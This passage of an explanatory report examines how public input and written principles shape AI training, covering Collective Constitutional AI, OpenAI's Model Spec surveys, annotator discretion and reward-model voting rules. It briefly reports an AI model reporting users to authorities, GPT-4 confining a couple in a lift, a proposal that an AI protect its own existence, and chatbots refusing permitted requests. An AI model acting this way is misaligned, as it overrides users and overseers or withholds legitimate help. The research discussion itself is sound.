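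Changing the order had a large effect, which surprised people who had considered it a detail. *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013) compared the effect with two extremes: no priority for nearby pupils and priority for all seats. Reversing the order while still reserving half the seats produced a change almost three-quarters as large as the difference between those extremes. Although the city had carefully negotiated the 50 percent figure, it had left most of the practical decision to whoever arranged the steps.

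*Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the study, proves that filling a school's reserved seats later, or reserving more of them, never reduces the number of nearby pupils it admits. In the small example, the school could fill the reserved seats first and still admit three nearby pupils by reserving three seats instead of two. Changing the order and changing the quota are two ways to make the same adjustment, but the city had voted on only one.

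Boston's software gave nearby children priority for half the seats, as the city had agreed, so its order was not clearly an error, even though the compromise was supposed to help nearby families. Filling the reserved seats first guarantees nearby children a minimum number of places, which matters when they do badly in the lottery. If the lottery order had been N1, N2, N3, N4, W1, W2, W3, W4, a school without reserved seats would have admitted no nearby pupils, while the reservation would have given them two places. Filling the open seats first adds places to those that nearby children win by luck. "Half the seats" could describe either policy, and the city had not said which it meant.

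Once the economists had explained this, Boston could no longer leave the order of filling seats to the software. Under the existing order, the neighbourhood priority had almost no effect. Reversing the order would have given nearby children far more places, which supporters of citywide choice would have resisted. In 2013 the city abandoned the priority altogether. Dur and colleagues credit this to greater openness about how the order had undermined the policy.

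Publishing the rules might not have revealed the problem earlier. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2020) asked 1,013 participants in an American survey panel to choose between reservation policies. People tended to overlook the order in which seats were filled, so they failed to distinguish guaranteeing a group a minimum number of seats from adding seats to those it would win anyway. The researchers found that this could lead people to support policies that served their own interests badly. A parent in Boston could have read that half the seats were reserved and that the program filled them first, and still have expected her child to benefit. She would have learned more from a list of the pupils admitted under each order.

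## Turning public statements into principles for training language models

Developers train chatbots to favour answers that fit written principles, because a chatbot's requests are too varied to handle with a fixed series of steps like Boston's school assignment rule. Within the same minute, a chatbot may have to answer a medical question, a complaint about a neighbour and a request for a campaign speech. Members of the public can also write these principles, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to use public input in this way.

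### How a model learns from principles

Anthropic's method, *Constitutional AI*, starts from an *AI constitution*, the document that collects a model's principles. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the training that follows:

1. Developers take a model that follows instructions, even bad ones, and give it harmful requests.
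2. A copy of the model criticizes each answer in light of one randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises the answer. They repeat this several times, with a new principle each time.
3. Developers train a new model on the revised answers, along with some ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a model acting as annotator judges which answer in each pair fits a randomly chosen principle better.
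5. Those verdicts train a *reward model*, which scores new answers, and the final model learns to write answers that score highly.

The objective function here is the reward model's score. Nobody writes down how much weight each idea gets in that score, but the random selection of principles during training partly determines it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model applies one principle at a time but is trained on each one many times. If 6 of 60 principles call for harmless answers, harmlessness decides about a tenth of the judgments, so an idea gains weight when the drafters repeat it.

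### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a sample of the American public to propose principles for a chatbot. Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements by other users. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it.

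| Step | What the participants decided | What the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Nothing | Who counted as the public |
| Seed statements | Nothing | All 21 of them |
| Proposals and votes | 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes | The voting format, and a rule that people vote on 30 statements before adding their own |
| Moderation | Nothing | Which 275 statements remained |
| Selection | How much support each statement had | The scoring formula and the cut-off |
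| Merging | Nothing | Which statements expressed the same idea |
| Rewriting | Nothing | The final wording |

The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers could not balance it by race using the survey company's tools. They also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew survey from March 2023 in which 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large minority of the public.

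The first voters needed something to vote on, so the researchers wrote seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. One prioritized the needs of marginalized communities, and another protected free speech even when the content might be harmful. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them and 275 statements remained after moderation. But the seeds were also meant to show people what a suitable statement looked like. Participants who copied the seeds' form would have written general maxims, even if the seeds themselves received few votes.

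Moderation removed about three quarters of the submissions. Few people would object to deleting duplicates, nonsense and offensive remarks, but the researchers also deleted statements they considered irrelevant. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. About two years later, the question had become relevant. By 2025, according to an Anthropic report that He and colleagues cite, the company's Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it detected what it classified as serious wrongdoing.

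### Where the threshold fell

The researchers did not simply count votes. Polis's software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement then received a score for *group-aware consensus*:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A makes up 65 percent of participants. If 99 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B support a statement, it has 89 percent support overall but scores only 0.69. A second statement, supported by 86 percent of each group, is slightly less popular but scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so the constitution would include only the second statement.

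*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this objection, because a large majority cannot outvote a sizeable group that disagrees with it. But it does little for minorities too small or scattered to form their own group. If a principle harmed 3 percent of each group because of a disability, they could all vote against it and it could still score 0.94. In this case the majority happened to be considerate, and the public's constitution emphasized disability more than Anthropic's did.

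The researchers based the cutoff score of 0.723 on the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, not on a theory of consensus. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the statements the public ranked highest until they also had 95. They reasoned that a document of similar length and density was more likely to work with their unmodified training method. Matching the number also made the two constitutions easier to compare.

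Chance probably decided whether some statements near the cut-off were included. If people spread their votes evenly, each of the 275 statements received at most about 140 votes, roughly 50 of them from the smaller group. With so few votes, a score can easily be off by 0.05 in either direction, and the median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off.

### Merging and rewriting

Anthropic's own constitution uses the word "harmless" six times, but the researchers included each idea only once in the public version because several people may have submitted the same thought without seeing one another's statements. Three researchers separately merged similar statements, then settled their differences by consensus.

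This made the model equally likely to apply each merged principle, whether the principle had almost unanimous support or had barely passed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some principles probably matter more to people than others, and they mention an alternative in which the model would draw principles in proportion to their scores. The votes would then have influenced the weights as well as the list. But agreement is an imperfect guide to importance, since nearly everyone may agree that a chatbot should be friendly without caring much about it.

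Finally, the researchers rewrote each statement in the form Constitutional AI needs. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They changed as few words as possible, but this still changed the meaning. Any reasonably polite answer satisfies the original, while the training version favours the more respectful of two answers even if both are respectful enough. This turns a minimum standard into a quantity to maximize, which a participant who wanted ordinary good manners did not ask for. The other principles may limit this effect, but the participants did not choose by how much.

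### What the public constitution changed

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other training data and the number of training steps. The two models were almost equally accurate on a general knowledge test (72.3 percent for the public model and 72.4 for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). In a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias than the standard one in all nine categories, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability.

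Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models' harmlessness ratings differed by 22 points, which means the higher-rated model would win about 53 percent of the time. The difference was barely significant, and the paper labels it inconsistently, so it is poor evidence that either model was safer.

The models differed most clearly on controversial questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the public model seems to have declined questions of political opinion more often. Its answers also matched the views of every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the standard model's did. Huang and colleagues attribute both patterns to the emphasis on objectivity in the constitution the public wrote.

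These results show that changing the constitution changed the model, mostly in directions that fit the new text. They don't show how faithfully the model follows any particular principle, which Huang and colleagues did not measure directly. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and testing AI constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how faithfully models follow individual principles.

### Conflicts that survived the vote

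He and colleagues criticize the process for producing conflicting principles. Participants proposed that the AI should accept people whatever their race, age, religion or sexual orientation, and also that developers should not train it on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) principles. The researchers filtered out such conflicts. (The two statements are not strictly contradictory, since many opponents of DEI programmes would say they accept everyone.) He and colleagues also point to unserious or harmful proposals, such as one that the AI must protect its own existence at all costs, and argue that the process lacked a reliable way to tell bad-faith proposals from unpopular but legitimate opinions.

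The threshold itself removes most direct contradictions. To score 0.723, a statement needs the support of at least 72.3 percent of each group. Any two statements that pass must therefore share at least 44.6 percent of each group as supporters. Two contradictory principles could both pass only if many people contradicted themselves, though this reasoning is approximate because participants voted on different selections of statements.

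The threshold can't remove conflicts between goals that everyone likes. The instruction to be as helpful to the user as possible often clashes with principles about safety, as He and colleagues note. A voter can sincerely support both, just as the town's voters supported both need and waiting time. The clash appears only when someone asks the chatbot for something both useful and dangerous, and the vote didn't establish which principle should then prevail. Huang and colleagues write that they left such trade-offs to the model and that choosing them will need much more human input. Some principles were also too vague to settle much. One called for the "most acceptable" response, so its effect depends on how the annotating model interprets it.

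### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document comparable to a constitution, describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All respondents could read English, which narrowed the sample considerably in some countries.

Participants ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and explained their choices. They did not write principles or read the Model Spec. Like Frisch's interviews with politicians, the survey relied on choices between concrete options, which leaves more for the researchers to interpret. OpenAI selected the prompts, used models to write the answers, and then had to infer a general rule from people's reactions to particular cases.

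To find disagreements, OpenAI had a model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranker about 80 percent of the time, which OpenAI describes as broad agreement with the document. But the figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this reading, so some of the agreement may come from the ranker having learned what people like.

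The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning them into amendments. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the researcher could not have read the responses of a much larger group.

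OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against its safety policy, practical difficulties and product changes already under way. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It had said that changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's order of authority were less likely to succeed.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, gives details of three proposals:

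| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more research and built safeguards |

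In these examples, OpenAI accepted public input that clarified an existing rule but rejected requests to permit something new. It had good reason to be cautious about tailored political messages, because someone who ranks one such message highly has not considered the effect of a campaign sending a different version to each of ten million voters. OpenAI concedes that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, for example erotica without considering the safety of children. That weakens the case for following the survey, but it is also a fault in the questions, which OpenAI wrote.

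OpenAI soon took up erotica again without another survey. In October 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reported the chief executive's announcement that ChatGPT would soon write it for verified adults. By March 2026 the company had backed away from the plan. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), one analyst pointed to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health, and another called the retreat a business decision. A large share of the surveyed participants had favoured the feature, so if public pressure did stop it, that pressure came from people considering harms the survey had left out.

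### Public criteria in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers returned to the same data in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). They studied the criteria that participants had written or rated for judging answers to each prompt. Participants rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). After models removed unusable entries, about 15,000 criteria remained across 986 prompts.

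The researchers published a full version, in which criteria can conflict, and a core version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full list includes criteria favouring both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that does not scold. Under the core list, which includes neither, the model should warn of the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the advantages of women in leadership and avoid encouraging men-only job advertisements. The core list alone therefore does not show that participants disagreed over whether to condemn the manager. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

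Even the full version needs a formula to weight the criteria, which multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at +5 therefore counts as much as one that a single person writes and rates at +10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Participants did not choose this trade-off between breadth and strength of support. The researchers note that other formulas may be better, and they released the data partly so that others could try them.

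In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores agreed with the group's combined ranking on about three quarters of the pairs of answers. The criteria therefore capture part of what people want, but they predict a group's preferences much better than an individual's.

Public input is one of several sources for OpenAI's Model Spec. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company says that many changes have come from public feedback, including comment forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. It calls much of the drafting "translation", by which it means making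 existing work on behaviour and policy simpler and more consistent.

### Editing and approval

Some editing is unavoidable, because over a thousand raw statements, many repetitive and some incomprehensible, would make a poor constitution. Huang and colleagues also did more than most to disclose their choices. They published the anonymized statements and votes, the code they used to build the constitution and a list of the decisions they had made, so anyone who thinks that 95 ideas were too few, or that the moderators deleted a good one, can at least make a specific complaint. OpenAI released its survey data too. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues more broadly that the public can read and debate written principles, whereas older training methods relied on the opaque choices of paid crowdworkers.

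But a complaint from outside is different from consent. Legislatures also employ drafters who merge and reword proposals, but legislators vote on the finished text. Huang and colleagues describe no such vote on the public constitution. OpenAI states that it did not check its final proposals with participants and that its interpretation may not match what they meant. Frisch's economist took the finished plan back to the politician for this reason.

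Going back to the participants would have been practical. For the follow-up to CoVal, Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 people from the original survey to rank new answers, and the same people could also have judged whether the edited criteria still expressed their views. For a constitution, participants would need to see both the final wording and the answers that a model trained on it rates higher. Someone who approved "most respectful" might change her mind after reading those answers.

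## How annotators and models interpret the principles

Once a developer has a final list of principles, annotators have to apply them to particular answers. Two annotators with the same list can still choose different answers, and chatbots trained on their choices will behave differently.

He and colleagues show how much can depend on the interpretation of one word, "harm". They had GPT-4 run a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. During a deadly epidemic and a strict lockdown, a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside. Its explanation was that confinement might be a harm but infection was a greater one, and it gave the same answer after the couple had spent 16 hours shouting and trying to pry the doors open. It later released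 them under the same wording of the law, on the ground that further confinement risked doing more harm than good.

### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Buyl and colleagues worked out when a list of principles leaves room for such choices. They take two answers to the same request and ask, for each principle separately, which answer fits it better. There are three possible results:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours one of the answers, and no principle favours the other.
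- Conflict: each answer has at least one principle in its favour.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

When the principles agree, they determine the verdict. When they conflict, the annotator has to decide which principle prevails. When they are indifferent between the options, the annotator has to base the verdict on something else.

In one example, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. One answer suggests that belief in God can be good for the friend. The other asks how the user wants to persuade the friend. The first fits "balance both sides" and "avoid harm" better, and the second fits "be helpful" and "be obedient" better. The other 17 principles on the list favour neither. Since each answer has two principles in its favour, counting them can't resolve the conflict, and the list permits either choice. The human annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet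 chose the first answer, while DeepSeek-V3 chose the second. The training data record only which answer won, so later readers can't tell that balance counted for more than helpfulness.

Buyl and colleagues use three measures to describe how an annotator handles such pairs. One of them, *arbitrariness*, is the share of consensus pairs in which the annotator picks the answer that the principles disfavor.

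*Priority* comes from the conflicts. The atheism verdict counts as a win for "balance both sides" over "be helpful", and many such results give each principle a rating, much as chess players get ratings from their games:

chance of siding with principle 1 over principle 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two ratings. If they are equal, the annotator sides with each principle half the time. The annotator sides with the higher-rated principle 73 percent of the time when it leads by one point, and 88 percent of the time when it leads by two.

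*Discrepancy* is the share of all pairs of principles that two annotators rank by priority in opposite orders. Zero means the same ranking, 100 percent means a complete reversal, and two random rankings would average about 50 percent.

### Human verdicts and trained models

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two public datasets in which people had marked the better of two answers. They used 2,354 test pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which comes from a group at Peking University. The 21 principles were the seed statements that researchers had written for Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution. Buyl and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which answer fitted each principle better. They gave it each pair in both orders and dropped the few cases where the order changed the judgment.

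The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. All the others showed either consensus or indifference. The table gives arbitrariness and discrepancy as percentages, with discrepancy measured against the human annotators.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU-SafeRLHF | Discrepancy, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9 | – | 14.4 | – |
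| Llama reward model | 21.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9 | 20.5 | 13.1 | 16.1 |
| Llama before training on human preferences | 66.1 | 69.0 | 48.2 | 51.3 |
| Llama after it | 67.3 | 71.2 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| Mistral before training on human preferences | 8.0 | 39.1 | 58.7 | 42.3 |
| Mistral after it | 9.1 | 43.9 | 60.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 35.1 | 0.9 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 36.6 | 6.9 | 22.2 |
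| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 52.8 | 7.7 | 16.1 |

On HH-RLHF, annotators went against the consensus of the principles in 28.9 percent of the cases where there was one. These annotators weren't working from the 21 principles, so their disagreement wasn't disobedience. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The figure therefore measures how much those intuitions differed from a list that other people wrote for another purpose. It also includes the annotators' mistakes and any that GPT-4o made in applying the principles.

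When principles conflicted, the HH-RLHF annotators most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though they did not favor any principle every time. They usually chose other principles over helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which makes sense in data about avoiding harm.

The reward models learned these priorities fairly well. Of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 principles, the Llama reward model ranked only about 30 differently from people. The language models trained with those reward models were much further off. The Llama language model reversed about 150 pairs, which is worse than a random ranking. Training on human preferences seems to have made little difference, since each model was about as far from people before training and the changes are within the margin of error.

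Buyl and colleagues conclude that carrying human discretion over from reward models to language models is an open problem. But the test may have measured the wrong skill, because the models were trained to write answers that score well and then tested on choosing between two answers written by another model. Llama may also have been too weak for the task, since it went against the consensus in two thirds of the HH-RLHF pairs before this training.

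GPT-4o's very low arbitrariness mostly shows that its judgments are consistent with each other, because it also judged the answers against each principle. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that using it this way may build its own views into the results, and that even deciding whether an answer fits "reject cruelty" can take discretion. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots.

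The question annotators answer can also change the ranking of the principles. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for which answer is more helpful and which is safer. The priorities in the helpfulness labels differ from those in the general verdicts on 26 percent of the pairs of principles, and the priorities in the safety labels differ from those in the general verdicts on 32 percent. GPT-4o's priorities differed from those in people's general verdicts on no larger a share of pairs than the priorities in people's helpfulness labels did.

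A developer can't remove the discretion just by editing the list of principles. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer pairs where none applies but probably creates more conflicts. Making them more specific reduces conflicts but may leave more pairs without guidance.

### Pooled verdicts as an election

Developers usually train one reward model on the verdicts of many annotators, without telling it who gave each verdict or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information *hidden context* and proves that the reward model then ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another randomly chosen answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward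 model that can give each answer any score.

Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers. Sixty of them rank A first, B second and C third. The other 40 rank B first, C second and A third.

| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

B gets the highest reward, although 60 percent of annotators prefer A to every other answer. If the developer had left out C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. Whoever chooses which answers to compare can therefore affect which one wins by including or leaving out another, much as the chair of a parliament can affect which of three budgets passes by choosing the order of votes.

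B is a reasonable result because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 people rank A last. Some people would choose the Borda count for this reason, but developers who use a standard training method adopt it without deciding to. In Anthropic's public constitution experiment, by contrast, the researchers deliberately chose their consensus formula and published it.

The rule also doesn't account for how much each answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose leaving it out benefits each of 80 richer users by one point and harms each of 20 poorer users by ten. The total harm is 200 points and the total benefit only 80, but the answer without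 the grant wins 80 percent of the comparisons.

Annotators who understand the rule have a reason to lie. The 60 people who like A best rank B second and C last. If they claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 and C's rises to 50, so A wins with 60.

The theorem also covers comparisons based on different objectives, such as those in HH-RLHF, where some are by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Constitutional AI draws a principle at random for each pair of answers, and this principle is also hidden context if the reward model's input doesn't include it. The reward model would then settle conflicts between principles by a Borda count that weights each principle by how often it is drawn. This would apply by default to any conflict the drafters had left unresolved.

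Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that annotators judged by different standards. In tests on HH-RLHF, penalizing answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers that complied with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, so annotators judging helpfulness would have scored those answers very differently from annotators judging harmlessness.

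### Five models and 56 rules

Annotators can disagree even when only one principle applies. A study by He and colleagues tested this with five open models, two from the Qwen family, two from Gemma and one from Llama. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in May 2023 and took real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Each model classified the chatbot's answer as complying or not complying with a rule.

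On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. On two of those rules, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations. One required the answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality, recognition, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination", and the other to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

The researchers measure disagreement by *entropy*:

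entropy = −(p × log₂ p + q × log₂ q)

Here p is the share of judges who say yes and q the share who say no. If all five judges agree, the entropy is 0. If one dissents, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.72. A split of three to two gives 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. The equality rule averaged 0.81 over 5,000 conversations, which indicates more disagreement than a single dissent.

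Some of this disagreement probably comes from how He and colleagues reworded the rules. Claude's constitution asked for comparisons, such as choosing the response that most supports freedom and equality. The researchers turned these into requirements, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom", which is the opposite of what the team behind the public constitution had done. A judge comparing two soup recipes can say that neither does more for equality. Under the reworded rule, the judge has to say whether a soup recipe "clearly recognizes" a right to equality, and cannot answer that the rule is irrelevant. One model may say no because the recipe never mentions equality, and another may say yes because nothing in it conflicts with equality. Disagreement might therefore be lower in real Constitutional AI training, which uses comparisons.

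The models also differed in how literally they applied the rules. He and colleagues told them to read each rule narrowly, by its exact words, and then broadly, by its purpose. Where the two readings led to opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which one matched the verdict the model gave without either instruction. All five models favoured the broad reading overall, some more than others, but most read a few rules narrowly, including a ban on content harmful to non-Western cultural traditions. He and colleagues infer that the same constitution could produce quite different chatbots depending on which model applies it during training.

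### Instructions for reading a rule

Courts face the same difficulty and have developed conventions for reading legal texts. He and colleagues turned 12 of these conventions into instructions for the models. The narrow reading corresponds to textualism, the view that judges should follow a law's words, and the broad reading to purposivism, the view that they should serve its aims. The other ten are more specific. One is to treat whatever a list omits as deliberately excluded, and another is to assume that every word adds something.

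They took the five rules that had divided the judges most, gave all five judges the same instruction, and measured whether the judges agreed more often.

| The answer must … | Entropy with no instruction | Most effective instruction | Entropy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | Treat what the rule omits as excluded | 0.55 |
| Indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | Assume that every word adds something | 0.57 |
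| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | Treat what the rule omits as excluded | 0.43 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | Follow the rule's purpose, or reconcile its parts | 0.40 |
| Demonstrate caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | Reconcile the rule's parts | 0.42 |

Instructions usually reduced disagreement among judges, but much remained, and no instruction worked best for every rule. The instruction to follow a rule's purpose was among the best for the rule on assumptions about the user but didn't help with the rule about human control. An instruction can also cause judges who had agreed to disagree. When the researchers counted these new disagreements against each instruction, only one of the 12 still helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

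Lower entropy means the judges agree more, but they may agree on a reading the drafters would reject. Lawyers have long argued over whether to follow a law's words or its purpose, and the choice often decides the case. A developer who picks one of these approaches for a whole constitution changes the effect of many principles at once, with no visible change to the published text.

### Rewriting a rule until readers agree

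The other remedy is to change the text. He and colleagues used a single Qwen model as the judge, applying each of the 12 reading instructions in turn, and chose the five rules on which these readings disagreed most. A smaller Qwen model then rewrote the rules, either through repeated prompting or after training that rewarded it for agreement among the readings and for staying close to the original wording.

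Small edits removed nearly all the disagreement. The entropy of a rule against long-term risks for humanity fell from 0.337 to 0.016 when "minimize long-term risks" was changed to "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks". Seven people compared the original rules with the rewritten ones. For each of the five rewrites that He and colleagues finally selected, most of the seven thought the meaning had stayed largely the same.

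One selected rewrite shows how judges can agree more when a rule requires less. The original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new rule required them not to "promote or condone" these things, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A soup recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so a strict reader would fail it under the original rule, but every reader would pass it under the new one. The judges probably agreed because nearly all ordinary conversations comply with the weaker rule. Anthropic's drafters may have wanted only this weaker requirement, but a chatbot trained on it would have less reason to object when a user defends torture.

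Prompting alone gave stranger results. One rewrite of the rule about long-term risks required every answer to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". The rewriting model had apparently fitted the rule to the few difficult conversations in its prompt. The researchers accept that a more consistent rule may not reflect its author's intent, and they want people to review the final text. The law students who reduced "undue hardship" to a poverty line had similarly made a rule easier to apply consistently but less faithful to its intent.

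### Three judges of the Model Spec

Developers could try to prevent such problems with a longer document that explains its principles and gives examples, as OpenAI's Model Spec does. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested the Model Spec in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They drew pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had models write requests for which no answer could satisfy both values. In one request, an employee wants a paragraph, with no caveats, assuring the board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs.

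Zhang and colleagues gave more than 300,000 requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the models' answers diverged substantially on over 70,000 of them. Much of this divergence is unsurprising, because the companies train their models on different documents. But five of the models came from OpenAI, which intended them all to follow the same Model Spec. The researchers had three of the twelve models, including OpenAI's own o3, judge whether the answers complied with the spec, and used the majority verdict.

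| OpenAI models' results | Random requests | Requests on which the five models' answers diverged strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| None complies | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when very different answers all fail, the document is probably at fault, since it may leave no way to comply. For example, a user might request sensitive information that could be used for research or to cause harm. A model that answers may break a safety rule, while one that refuses breaks the instruction to "assume best intentions". But a difficult request can cause both disagreement and failure even when the document is consistent, so the correlation between them doesn't by itself show that the document is at fault.

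A document can also be consistent but leave too much open. When a user in danger asked how to make self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing, a difference that would matter a great deal to a frightened user. The judges found every answer compliant.

The three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) often disagreed with one another. On 5,000 answers, Claude found problems in 48.1 percent, o3 in 35.5 percent and Gemini in 36.5 percent. Any two of them agreed on about 72 percent of the answers on average. At those rates, judges who gave their verdicts at random would agree on about 52 percent. *Fleiss' kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the judges covered:

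kappa = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42

A kappa of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues call 0.42 moderate.

o3 and Claude disagreed about a chatbot's response to a parent who wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The chatbot supplied a long list of other topics. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it unreliable. The Model Spec required factual accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues found it unclear whether a deliberate omission breaks that requirement.

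Guidance on how to read instructions was another source of disagreement. A user asked a chatbot for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust, written in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the chatbot declined. Under the Model Spec, models should respect the letter and spirit of instructions, like a conscientious employee who may politely object to a request that runs against the user's interests. Gemini approved the refusal based on this passage, but Claude disapproved because another passage allows a model to transform user-supplied text, even if it is sensitive.

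Worked examples have a similar weakness, because they can guide a model only after someone has decided which new cases resemble them. In one of the Model Spec's examples, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and Zhang and colleagues consider this inconsistent with the tobacco example. The comparison is debatable, since the essay would have to argue for a false claim and the business plan need not contain one.

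### Vague text or mistaken reader

Drawing on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that this gap can never close completely. A general principle leaves open which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read its terms and how much it counts against other principles. Adding more principles doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide whether the new ones apply and which take priority. If the principles don't settle a case, the verdict has to come from something else, such as the instructions to annotators, a tie-breaking rule or the method of pooling votes.

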